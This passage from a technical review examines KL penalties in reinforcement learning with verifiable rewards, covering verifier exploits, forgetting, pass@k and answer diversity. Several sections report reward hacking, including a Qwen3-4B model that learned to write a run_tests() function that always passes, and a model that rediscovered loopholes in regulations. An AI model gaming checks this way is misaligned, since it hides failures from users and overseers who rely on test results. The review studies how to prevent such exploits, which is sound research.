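which is positive when A/(A + R) is greater than p. For example, suppose the policy gives a wrong answer equally often on all 64 prompts, and it passes on 16 of them. Then A/(A + R) is 0.25. Training pushes the answer up while the overall pass rate is below 25% and down afterwards. If the answer passes everywhere, the ratio is 1 and the push is always upwards.

This argument covers only the effect of the same answer on different prompts. Li and colleagues found that this effect usually predicted the direction of the total effect between prompts, but that the other influences were about as large. The argument is therefore better for identifying which errors are dangerous than for forecasting the final exploit share.

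A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference mix. With separate wrong strings, raising β to 0.3 kept the exploit share from falling and reduced accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. About two thirds of that loss comes from restoring the reference mix, since a policy that always passed with an exploit share of 0.128 would have an accuracy of about 0.87. The rest comes from answers that fail the check, and a smaller β would produce fewer of them.

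When all problems share one string, the pull towards 0.128 should help whenever unpenalised training would end well above it, as it did at a learning rate of 0.003. But the researchers varied β only at a learning rate of 0.001, where most runs with a shared string showed little or no amplification. The experiment therefore shows the drawback of a penalty much better than its possible benefit. The researchers say a penalty should be used only if the reference policy's mix of passing answers is better than the mix training would otherwise reach.

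Correcting the check avoids having to predict which mix is better. In another experiment, the check accepted two wrong strings on every problem, one common to all problems and one specific to each. Accuracy was 0.987 when the check stopped accepting the common string and 0.909 when it stopped accepting the specific ones. Both corrections removed the same number of errors, so an error count would not distinguish them. At the higher learning rate, the gap in accuracy grew to 38 percentage points.

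It is uncertain how far this carries over to large models. The researchers planted the wrong answers during supervised training, and they counted errors as shared only if they were identical strings. In a language model, a shared error might instead be a general habit, such as writing code that recognises the tests. The researchers suggest that differences in how much errors are shared might explain why some studies find that reinforcement learning amplifies exploits and others don't, but they did not test this on language models.

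### When correctness falls as the pass rate rises

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give an exact condition for training against a fixed pass/fail check to reduce correctness. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They assume that the check accepts every correct answer and that training follows the exact gradient in very small steps. Let p be the pass rate over all prompts and q the exploit share of passing answers, so that the policy is correct with probability p(1 − q). Then

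$$\frac{d}{dt}\bigl[p(1-q)\bigr]=(1-q)\frac{dp}{dt}-p\,\frac{dq}{dt}$$

If p is the pass rate and q is the share of passing answers that are exploits, correctness falls when the loss from a rising exploit share, p·dq/dt, exceeds the gain from more passing answers, (1 − q)·dp/dt. At a pass rate of 80% and an exploit share of 20%, raising the pass rate by one percentage point adds 0.8 points of correct answers, and raising the exploit share by one point cancels that gain. At the tilted target for a single prompt, q doesn't change, so the loss is always zero.

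In gradient training, two effects determine whether q rises. The first always pushes q up, because exploits contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to how common they already are. The second comes from the changes that favour correct answers over failing ones. If these changes also favour exploits over correct answers, q rises faster, but if they work against exploits, q rises more slowly or falls.

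Moya and colleagues simulated this with eight prompts, 48 possible answers per prompt, and a starting pass rate of two thirds. If q is the exploit share, the first effect started at 4q and the second at −1, so the exploit share initially grew only if q was above 0.25.

| Starting exploit share | Sum of the two effects at the start | Correctness as the pass rate rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.6 | rose |
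| 0.3 | +0.2 | rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | +1.0 | fell throughout |

The run that started at 0.3 is the most worrying for a developer, because early checks of quality would have shown real improvement. But the outcome also depends on the features of the failing answers. With the starting share held at 0.3, changing only those features could make correctness decline early, decline late or rise throughout.

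They also prove a limit on what a developer can guarantee from the check alone. Suppose the policy produces two groups of passing answers, X and Y. Either X is correct and Y consists of exploits, or the reverse. The check gives the same rewards in both cases, so training produces the same data and the same updates. Success means making Y less common but not X in the first case, and X less common but not Y in the second. No update can do both, so no method that uses only the prompts, the policy's outputs and the check's verdicts can guarantee fewer exploits without a loss of correct answers.

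This argument also applies to gradient regularisation and to a KL penalty, whose pull towards the reference is the same in both worlds. The KL penalty does limit the change in the probability of exploits to at most √(KL/2), but this bound is loose at useful divergences. Guaranteeing a change of no more than 10 percentage points requires a divergence of at most 0.02 nats, while the limiting policy in the three-outcome model is 2.29 nats from its reference. The bound also limits how much training can reduce the probability of exploits.

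The proof is consistent with a penalty working well on particular tasks. If a developer knows that most of the reference policy's passing answers are correct, which the check alone doesn't show, they can rule out worlds in which most of them are wrong. The case for the penalty then depends on that knowledge.

Auditing some of the passing answers gives more direct information. Moya and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model whose task was to replace digits in a sequence by given rules. The check looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those digits. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% failing answers. GRPO then raised the pass rate to 99.4%, but only 2.2% of answers were correct.

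If the starting model reproduced the training mixture on every prompt, conditioning it on passing would make half of its answers correct. Holding the policy to the reference mix would therefore have produced a far higher share of correct answers than GRPO did. The researchers did better still by using audit results to push the policy away from exploits while leaving the growth of the pass rate roughly unchanged. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every passing answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The audits in this task were always right, which is harder to arrange when experts have to judge long proofs or large programs.

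## What do training runs with verifiable rewards show?

In theory, a KL penalty helps under a pass/fail check only if the reference policy's mix of passing answers is better than the mix that training would otherwise reach. Many developers who train reasoning models on such checks have removed the penalty. They mostly cite exploration, speed and cost, so their choice is weak evidence about whether the penalty protects true reward. Controlled comparisons are more informative, but few exist, and most used fairly small models.

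### Why developers removed the penalty

The original version of GRPO had a KL penalty. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that three later versions, DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO, removed it on the argument that staying too close to the reference policy may limit how well a model learns to reason. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it from their 2026 software engineering model "to accelerate RL improvement", and that Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

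*HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) describes a reasoning model that NAVER Cloud, a Korean technology company, trained with GRPO, using different divergence penalties for two kinds of reward. The team removed the penalty for mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, where a program could check the answer. Early experiments had indicated that the penalty kept the model from exploring diverse behaviour, and running the reference model took a lot of computation. When the reward came from a reward model trained on preference comparisons, the team set β to 0.1, which it calls a relatively strong penalty, to favour stable training over exploration.

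This split matches the theory, because a reward model, unlike a pass/fail check, can rank exploits above good answers. But the team does not mention overoptimisation as a reason for either choice, and it describes the early experiments without giving accuracy figures. Its reward for checkable questions also combined the correctness check with partial rewards for following format rules and for writing in the language of the prompt, and a wrong answer can earn both partial rewards.

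Developers have three separate motives for weakening or removing the penalty in these recipes. The first, which Lambert gives as the general explanation for the penalty's smaller role, is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models, so the penalty has less to prevent. The second is exploration. A given β holds the tilted target back most on prompts that the reference policy rarely passes, and a model has the most to learn from those prompts. The third is to avoid using a reference model. A developer has to keep a second set of weights available and run it over every sampled answer, whether β is 0.1 or 0.0001. If a small penalty makes no visible difference to accuracy, removing it saves that storage and computation.

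Only the first motive for dropping the penalty depends on the reward being accurate. A developer could drop the penalty to encourage exploration or save compute even if the check had serious loopholes. Developers also tend to compare training recipes by benchmark scores that come from similar checks. A policy that gets wrong answers past the check in training may also get them past the one used in evaluation, which would make removing the penalty look harmless.

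Other parts of a training recipe may also prevent some of the exploits that the penalty is meant to prevent. Before training, the HyperCLOVA X Team sampled several answers to each question from the starting model and discarded questions on which every answer failed or every answer passed. On a question the model cannot solve, a rare exploit would be the only answer rewarded. Discarding these questions removes many of the opportunities for training to reinforce an exploit, although a question would stay in the set if an exploit had already appeared among its sampled answers.

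A policy trained without the penalty doesn't necessarily move far from its starting point. Lambert shows a run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with a verifiable reward and no penalty (β = 0). Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. He considers this a healthy run and says that a very large divergence usually indicates a bug or a broken model. Developers can therefore still use the divergence as a warning sign when they no longer penalise it.

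### How the implementation can change the result

Comparing runs with and without a penalty is informative only if the code applies the intended penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports the effects of incorrectly applied penalties on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained both models on competition mathematics, with a reward for matching the known answer and penalty coefficients (β) from 0.05 to 1.

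The training runs combined two estimates of the divergence with two ways of applying them. The simpler estimate is the log-ratio of policy to reference probability for the sampled output. The other is ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ is the reference probability divided by the policy probability. Developers often prefer the second because it varies less from sample to sample. The code can subtract either estimate from the reward as a penalty on that output, or add it to the training loss and differentiate it.

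Both estimates have the right average, but they are not interchangeable. In the earlier example, the policy gives output A a probability of 0.9 and output B 0.1, while the reference policy gives each 0.5.

| Estimate | Output A | Output B | Average over the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| ρ − 1 − ln ρ | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward lowers the reward for A and raises it for B, which moves the policy back towards an even split. Subtracting the other estimate lowers the reward for B far more than for A. Training with this penalty then makes B even rarer and moves the policy further from the reference.

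In the loss, it is the log-ratio that fails. For each sampled output, its gradient is the gradient of the policy's log-probability. Averaged over the policy's outputs, this is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

The penalty then has no effect on average and only adds noise. Placing the other estimate in the loss lowers the swapped divergence that Tang and Munos described, one token at a time. Many GRPO implementations use this version.

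| Estimate | Place | Average effect | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Reward | Lowers the KL divergence | Stable |
| Log-ratio | Loss | None | Similar to β = 0, or unstable |
| ρ − 1 − ln ρ | Reward | Can push the policy away from the reference | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| ρ − 1 − ln ρ | Loss | Lowers the swapped divergence for each token | Stable |

With the log-ratio in the loss, Qwen's accuracy at β = 0.05 and 0.1 was similar to its accuracy without a penalty. A developer who ran only that comparison might conclude that KL penalties make no difference, while one who subtracted the other estimate from the reward might conclude that they ruin training. Both results would be due to how the penalty was coded, so they wouldn't be evidence about the penalty in the formula.

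The two stable versions also performed differently. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with the log-ratio in the reward were on average 6% higher in relative terms than with the other stable version on mathematics tests, and 19% higher on university-level science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Putting either estimate in both the reward and the loss also gives the correct gradient, and on Qwen at β = 0.1, both of these combined versions beat the usual GRPO penalty.

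Even with the correct gradient, accuracy fell as β rose. This is expected in theory when nearly every answer that passes the check is right, which should be the case when the check compares a final answer with a known one. But the smallest β in this comparison was 0.05, fifty times the value Lu and colleagues used in their standard GRPO runs. The result is therefore good evidence that a strong penalty lowers accuracy on such tasks, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a very small one.

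### Collapse and drift from the sampling policy

Long training runs on verifiable rewards often end in collapse, a sharp drop in accuracy. Unlike overoptimisation, a collapse also lowers the measured reward, so a developer can notice it without auditing answers. A constraint that prevents collapse makes the optimisation more reliable, which would be useful even if the reward were perfect.

Lu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on about 8,500 mathematics problems. Their GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.001, and their DAPO runs had no penalty. Both methods collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps. The researchers then repeated GRPO with a stronger penalty, β = 0.04. Training collapsed later, but accuracy was substantially lower than with their own method, PrAg-PO.

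PrAg-PO has no KL penalty. It varies the instructions that accompany each problem, for example by asking for free-form reasoning or for a separate step that checks the answer. It also rewards the model for following the requested format. In one case, accuracy kept improving for more than 2,000 training steps. The table gives accuracy averaged over all test questions, in per cent.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
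|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.4 | 53.5 | 32.9 |
| GRPO, β = 0.001 | 48.4 | 56.5 | 54.1 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 49.6 | 57.6 | 60.7 |
| PrAg-PO, no penalty | 51.8 | 62.3 | 62.0 |

The gap between the GRPO and DAPO rows does not isolate how much the penalty lowers accuracy, because DAPO also loosens PPO's limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability. That change alone could explain the difference. The reported checkpoints are also the ones that scored best on these same tests, which avoids most of the harm from a late collapse because the best checkpoint comes before it. Delaying collapse then helps only if accuracy keeps rising in the meantime, and with β = 0.04 it did not rise enough to catch up.

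Lambert describes a similar trade-off in TMax, a 2026 training recipe he helped develop for models that work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits the penalty (β = 0). The team attributes the instability to drift from the policy that produced the samples, which matters more in their setting than drift from the starting model. Problems became more common when tasks took more than 10 turns and did not occur below 5.

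Several features of large training runs cause this kind of drift. One program, designed for speed, samples the answers, and another updates the weights. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with the same weights. Developers also keep sampling while the weights change so that hardware doesn't sit idle. An answer may then come from a policy several updates old, or begin under one version and finish under the next.

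Small differences in token probabilities compound over a long answer. If the two programs assign every token probabilities that differ by 1%, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 1,000-token answer differ by a factor of about 21,000. Training algorithms use the ratio of the two probabilities to correct for the mismatch, and a few extreme ratios can dominate an update.

PPO and GRPO clip the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, commonly at about 0.8 and 1.2. This ratio can be a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005, the ratio is 5, which is outside the limits, although the policy behaves almost as before. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.84, which is within the limits, although the model now writes something else four times as often. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization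 (DPPO), one of the 2026 methods that Lambert describes, instead measures the change in probability, which is 0.0004 in the first case and 0.15 in the second, and leaves a token out of the update if the change is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also leave out tokens on which the sampling and training policies differ too much, but they still measure the difference with ratios.

These limits serve a different purpose from a KL penalty because their reference policy changes during training. Suppose each update moves the policy 0.001 nats from the previous version. If every update goes in the same direction, the square roots of these divergences roughly add up, so after 100 updates the policy could be about 10 nats from its starting point. An exploit that becomes slightly more common with each update can stay within the limit every time. Limiting drift from the sampling policy may still slow the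 exploit's growth, as PPO's clipping seems to have done in Gao and colleagues' runs with reward models, but it doesn't cap how common the exploit can become.

A penalty towards the starting model can still help when the training answers come from policies well behind the current one. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports such runs for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and Qwen3-4B on number puzzles, with β = 0.005. Both stable versions of the penalty steadied training that was unstable without one. A likely reason is that policies held close to a common reference also stay closer to one another, which makes old samples less misleading.

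A small penalty can raise true reward even when the check is accurate, if training would otherwise break down. The *Comedy* runs had only the usual clipping to protect against stale samples. A developer who directly limits drift from the sampling policy may get the stability without the loss of reward that TMax reported, which would explain why recent recipes for tool use have moved toward this approach.

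### Does the penalty stop models from gaming the check?

Math problems with known answers leave little room for exploits, but programming tasks leave more because a model may be able to interfere with the tests. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a grader with a deliberate loophole to test whether a KL penalty prevents such exploits.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems from the coding-practice website LeetCode. They told the model in every problem that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution. The grader gave 3 points if the solution passed the real tests or if the model supplied its own version of `run_tests()` that ran without an error, so a function that tested nothing earned as much as a correct solution. Code that compiled could earn another half point in either case.

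After training, the researchers measured accuracy with the real tests. They counted an answer as an exploit if its solution was wrong and it defined a test function that always passed. The table gives percentages under the training instructions, which asked for correct and efficient code, and under instructions that forbade exploits.

| | Accuracy, training instructions | Exploits, training instructions | Accuracy, exploits forbidden | Exploits, exploits forbidden |
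|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.0 | 0.0 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 45.4 | 49.8 | 44.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 40.7 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 0.0 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty under the default prompt | 44.2 | 0.2 | 44.9 | 0.0 |

The KL penalty removed the exploit completely, but also most of the improvement from training. The penalised model's accuracy stayed within 3 points of the starting model's under all four sets of instructions the researchers tried. The unpenalised model solved more problems, even though about half its answers were exploits. Correct solutions and exploits together made up 95% of its answers, so it had learned to use the loophole on nearly every problem it failed to solve.

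Whether the penalty raised true reward here depends on how bad an exploit is. If an exploit is no worse than an honest failure, the penalty lowered true reward, because it reduced accuracy by 4.7 percentage points under the training instructions. The penalised model is better if the added harm from an exploit exceeds about 9% of the value of a correct solution (4.7 divided by 49.8). Most users would probably put the harm higher than that, because a test function that always passes hides the failure from anyone who relies on it.

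Accuracy varied across repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points for the unpenalised model and 1.8 for the penalised one, so the 4.7-point difference between them could be due to chance. Chance can't explain the difference in exploits, which appeared in about half of one model's answers and none of the other's.

The unpenalised result also shows how far real training can depart from the tilted target, which preserves the reference policy's mix of passing answers. The starting model produced no exploits in the evaluation, so under that target they should have stayed a small minority wherever the model could solve the problem. But the same fake test function works on every problem, and in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments, training kept making a wrong answer more likely if it passed on every prompt. The unpenalised run sampled about 51,000 answers, so even an exploit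 that the starting model writes once in several thousand attempts would probably have appeared and earned full reward.

The penalty probably worked so well because it kept the exploit too rare for training to reinforce within the experiment's 200 updates. Suppose the starting model writes the exploit once in a million attempts at a problem it can't solve. Always writing it would put the policy 13.8 nats from the starting model on that problem. The penalty for this would be 0.05 × 13.8, or about 0.7, while the reward would rise by 3. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers, which changes these numbers but is unlikely to make the penalty outweigh the gain. The optimum of the penalised objective would therefore still be full of exploits on unsolvable problems. If the penalty only kept the exploit rare, a longer run could bring it back, and a clean result after a short run would not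 prove that β is large enough.

The last row of the table shows the result of a modified penalty, which reduced accuracy much less. Zhao and colleagues still trained the model under the programming instructions, but applied the penalty only to answers it gave without a system prompt, the text that normally sets a model's role. This kept the policy close to the starting model when there was no system prompt, while leaving it free to change under the programming instructions.

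This may have worked because behaviour learned under one set of instructions often spreads to others. In the unpenalised run, the exploit appeared in 42% of answers without a system prompt, although the model had never trained that way. The modified penalty discourages the exploit in that setting because the starting model almost never writes it. The researchers hypothesise that this also makes the exploit rarer under the training instructions, so training has fewer chances to reinforce it, but they did not test this separately.

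The comparison somewhat favours the modified penalty. The researchers varied its strength from 0.01 to 1 and found that the smallest value already kept exploits at or below 0.7% under ordinary instructions. Larger values mainly reduced accuracy. They report results for the ordinary penalty only at 0.05, so a weaker one might also have removed the exploit with less loss of accuracy. The experiment covers a single 4-billion-parameter model and one loophole, which the problem text pointed towards. The penalty might be less effective against several different kinds of loopholes, some already familiar to the starting model.

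Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* that a KL penalty made almost no difference. They simulated real regulations that had once contained loopholes, with the later amendments removed. A model proposed a plan in ordinary language, such as a cheap way for a traveller to reach a destination. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated the plan into actions, worked out the consequences under fixed rules, and calculated a score. This scoring method is more structured than asking a judge model for its opinion, but it is not a pass/fail check, and translation errors could affect the reward.

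The researchers used a variant of GRPO to train the policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters. Nobody asked it to look for loopholes, but in the airline example it proposed booking a flight with a connection and leaving the airport there, because the longer journey was cheaper than a direct ticket. After each round of training, a language model wrote a rule against each loophole the policy had found, and the simulation added these rules to the prompt. The main measure was the share of real amendments that closed a loophole the policy had rediscovered. Without a penalty, this share was 61% across 32 sets of regulations.

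They tested the KL penalty on insider trading rules, international tax rules and bankruptcy law.

| | β = 0 | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tax | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Bankruptcy | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

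There is no trend across values of β, even though the largest is 500 times the smallest. Making sampling less random was the most effective of the other defences. It lowered the average to 0.57, partly by reducing the variety of plans that training could learn from.

This experiment is a weak test of the penalty. A loophole counts as found if it appears in any successful plan, so a penalty could make exploits much rarer without changing the score. The runs in this comparison lasted only 10 rounds, so the policy may not have moved far enough for the penalty to matter. A moderate effect would also be hard to see, because the experiment used only three sets of regulations and scores jump by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring values of β.

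The starting model's behaviour better explains the difference from the programming experiment. When Liu and colleagues sampled plans from the starting model, with as many attempts as in training, the plans already covered 54% of the amendments across the 32 sets of regulations. Training added only 7 or 8 percentage points. In the programming experiment, the starting model produced no exploits in the evaluation, and training raised them to about half of all answers. This fits the three-outcome model, in which a penalty protects well only against exploits that start out rare. A developer can check whether exploits are already common before training by sampling from the starting model and examining the answers that pass.

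## If the reward is exact, what reasons for a constraint remain?

Suppose a check accepts every correct answer to a mathematics problem and rejects everything else. The check has no errors to exploit, so a higher reward always means more correct answers on the training problems. But the developer may also want the model to write code and answer science questions as well as before, or to find several different solutions to a hard problem, and the check measures neither. If true reward includes these abilities, it can fall while the model gets better at mathematics. A limit on divergence might prevent that.

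### Loss of earlier skills

Training on one task changes weights that other tasks also use, and the resulting loss of earlier skills is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming. They compared GRPO, using a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty, with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. GRPO improved the new skill with almost no loss of old ones. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only with a much larger loss of old skills.

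Of the measurements the researchers tried, the KL divergence from the starting model on the new task's inputs best predicted forgetting. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network on images of digits and clothes, then only on telling odd digits from even ones, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. A quadratic in the divergence fitted this decline with an R² of 0.96, while measures of how far the weights had moved gave 0.34 to 0.58. Lambert quotes the 0.96 from this toy experiment, but the R² for the language models was 0.71.

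This divergence, called forward KL, averages over the starting model's outputs. The standard penalty uses reverse KL, which averages over the policy's outputs. In the earlier two-output example, cutting output B from 50% to 0.1% gives a reverse KL of 0.69 nats but a forward KL of 2.8. Forward KL grows quickly when a policy stops doing something the starting model did, which is what forgetting involves. Reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well in the toy network (0.93), but a low reverse KL doesn't guarantee a low forward KL. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that forward KL can rise sharply under an ordinary reverse-KL penalty, and that a penalty strong enough to keep both low also suppresses useful exploration.

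A further test suggests that the divergence matters more than the training method. In the digit task, any even label was correct for an even digit, so many labellings were fully accurate. When Shenfeld and colleagues used the one closest to the starting model's own predictions, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning normally stays close to the starting model because it can only reinforce answers the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with a pass/fail reward, reinforcement learning converges to the always-passing policy nearest the starting model. Their proof models training as repeatedly keeping the passing samples and refitting the model to them. Ordinary gradient ascent can end at a different policy, as shown earlier.

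These results support a penalty less strongly than they first appear to. None of the reinforcement learning runs used one, and they caused very little forgetting, so a penalty would have had little to prevent. A penalty also acts only on the training prompts, while the skills at risk are mostly used on other prompts.

### Training on earlier data as well

Replay, which mixes earlier data into the new training, is a more direct way to keep old skills. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies a model that mixes an old behaviour, with weight w, and a new one. If the two don't overlap, the loss for supervised training on new examples alone includes the term ln(1/(1 − w)), which is smallest at w = 0. Training therefore removes the old behaviour even if the model already represents it perfectly. With replay, if 5% of the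 examples are old, the loss is smallest at w = 5%.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can keep the old behaviour without replay in this model, but only because the researchers assume that the target distribution contains that behaviour. A penalty computed on mathematics prompts doesn't put programming answers into the target, so any protection for programming has to come from the weights the two tasks share.

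Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, compared replay directly with a penalty. They trained a model with 0.76 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 12,000 updates. The replay runs also used a corpus of web text, mathematics, code and reasoning examples, similar to the model's earlier training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with mathematics and coding each averaged over two benchmarks. MMLU tests general knowledge and SciQ tests science. The last column gives the change in prediction loss, in nats per token, on unseen documents of the same kinds as those in the replay corpus. Lower is better.

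| | Mathematics | Coding | MMLU | SciQ | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.2 | 16.5 | 37.0 | 51.0 | 0 |
| No replay, β = 0 | 24.8 | 20.3 | 37.1 | 50.2 | +0.074 |
| 0.2% replay | 24.5 | 18.7 | 40.0 | 54.3 | −0.052 |
| 2% replay | 24.0 | 15.4 | 40.7 | 67.0 | −0.127 |
| 5% replay | 23.9 | 15.9 | 40.8 | 65.1 | −0.147 |
| 2% replay, falling to zero by halfway | 24.8 | 18.9 | 40.1 | 64.3 | −0.063 |

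They then repeated the run without replay at β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, adding the penalty to the loss as many GRPO implementations do. Raising β reduced the rise in prediction loss, but β = 0.1 also lowered mathematics accuracy substantially. Every run with at least 0.2% replay beat every penalised run on MMLU, and every run with at least 0.5% replay also did so on SciQ. No penalised run matched replay's combination of good mathematics accuracy, lower prediction loss and higher MMLU and SciQ scores.

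However, part of replay's advantage is new learning. Without replay or a penalty, the model's MMLU and SciQ scores hardly changed, so a penalty had little to restore. Replay raised both scores well above their starting values, and a penalty that pulls the model towards its starting point has no obvious way to do that. Extra data alone doesn't explain the gain, and the timing seems to matter too, because a model that trained on the same corpus before reinforcement learning reached only 37.5 on MMLU and 53.0 on SciQ.

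Replay also reduced coding accuracy, which rose from 16.5% to 20.3% with mathematics training alone but ended below its starting level with 2% replay. Phasing replay out by the halfway point avoided most of that loss. The weaker KL penalties left coding accuracy higher than replay did, so a developer who cared mainly about coding might prefer one of them, or training with neither a KL penalty nor replay.

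The experiment covers one small model and one training task, but it agrees with InstructGPT's experience of mixing in pre-training text.

### Success over several attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a policy solves a problem with probability s at each independent attempt, its pass@k on that problem is

$$1-(1-s)^k$$

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is 99.7%. If training makes it always solve one problem and never the other, pass@1 rises to 50% but pass@16 falls to 50%. With a reliable check, a developer can sample 16 answers and keep one that passes, so the drop in pass@16 is a real loss of performance.

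Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, found the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They trained it to write database queries on the Bird benchmark, then tested it on Bird, on another query benchmark called Spider, and on mathematics. In the table, "one attempt" is pass@1, which they measured by always choosing the most likely next token. The mathematics column averages six benchmarks at 8 to 64 attempts each. All figures are percentages.

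| | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one attempt | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward-KL method | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
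| Jensen–Shannon method | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The ordinary penalty recovered about half of GRPO's loss in pass@16 on Bird without lowering single-attempt accuracy. It made no difference to pass@16 on Spider, and the mathematics score was lower with the penalty than without it. Almost two thirds of the mathematics gap comes from two small competition sets, where a single problem is worth 2.5 or 3.3 points, so the gap is weak evidence that the penalty makes forgetting worse. But there is no sign that the penalty preserved mathematical ability.

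The forward-KL method did much better outside the training task, but it changes more than the direction of the divergence. Before training, the researchers sampled eight answers to each question from the starting model and set aside the questions with at least six correct answers. On those questions, the model trained only to imitate a correct answer it had already given. On the rest, it trained for reward with no penalty. The researchers describe this as a form of experience replay. The Jensen–Shannon method uses the same split with a more symmetric divergence.

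The Jensen–Shannon method needed very little replay. When the researchers set aside for replay only the 692 of 8,958 questions that the model had solved in all eight attempts, the method reached a pass@16 of 73.5% on Bird and 87.2% on Spider. Applying both the reward and the divergence term to every question raised these scores to 76.6% and 90.3%, but single-attempt accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%, below that of plain GRPO.

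Reverse KL sometimes works better than forward KL. It did in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices more random than was useful. Pass@k can also rise with training. When Li, Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, its average over many attempts rose from 65.4% to 67.7% with GRPO and to 68.0% with a reverse-KL penalty.

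Theory also suggests that the drop in pass@k is a kind of forgetting, which would explain why replay helps. At the tilted target, the pass rate rises on every prompt that the starting model passes only some of the time, so pass@k rises too. If pass@k falls instead, then training on some problems must have made the model worse at others, or the gains must not have carried over to the test problems.

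### Variety among correct answers

A high pass@k doesn't require variety. A policy that gives the same correct proof every time has a pass@k of 100%, but it is of little use to a mathematician who wants to see a different approach.

Two passing answers with equal rewards keep the same probability ratio as in the reference model at every β, as shown earlier for exploits. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) applies this to correct answers. Suppose the reference model gives a standard proof 15% of the time and an unusual one 0.01% of the time, a ratio of 1,500 to 1. If these are the only correct answers, a trained policy that always passes still has only about a 6% chance of producing the unusual proof at least once in 100 attempts. Switching to forward KL doesn't change the ratio.

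Small differences in reward make the concentration far worse. At β = 0.001, an answer that scores 0.1 more than an equally common one becomes e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely. A minor bonus for format or length can then lead to a single style of answer, even if the correctness check is perfect.

Whether this counts as "mode collapse" depends on the definition. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every output the reference policy can produce keeps a probability above zero. GX-Chen and colleagues require all good answers to have a high probability. Both results are correct, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will almost never be sampled. However, when correct answers have equal rewards, the penalty's target preserves the starting model's variety among them without adding any.

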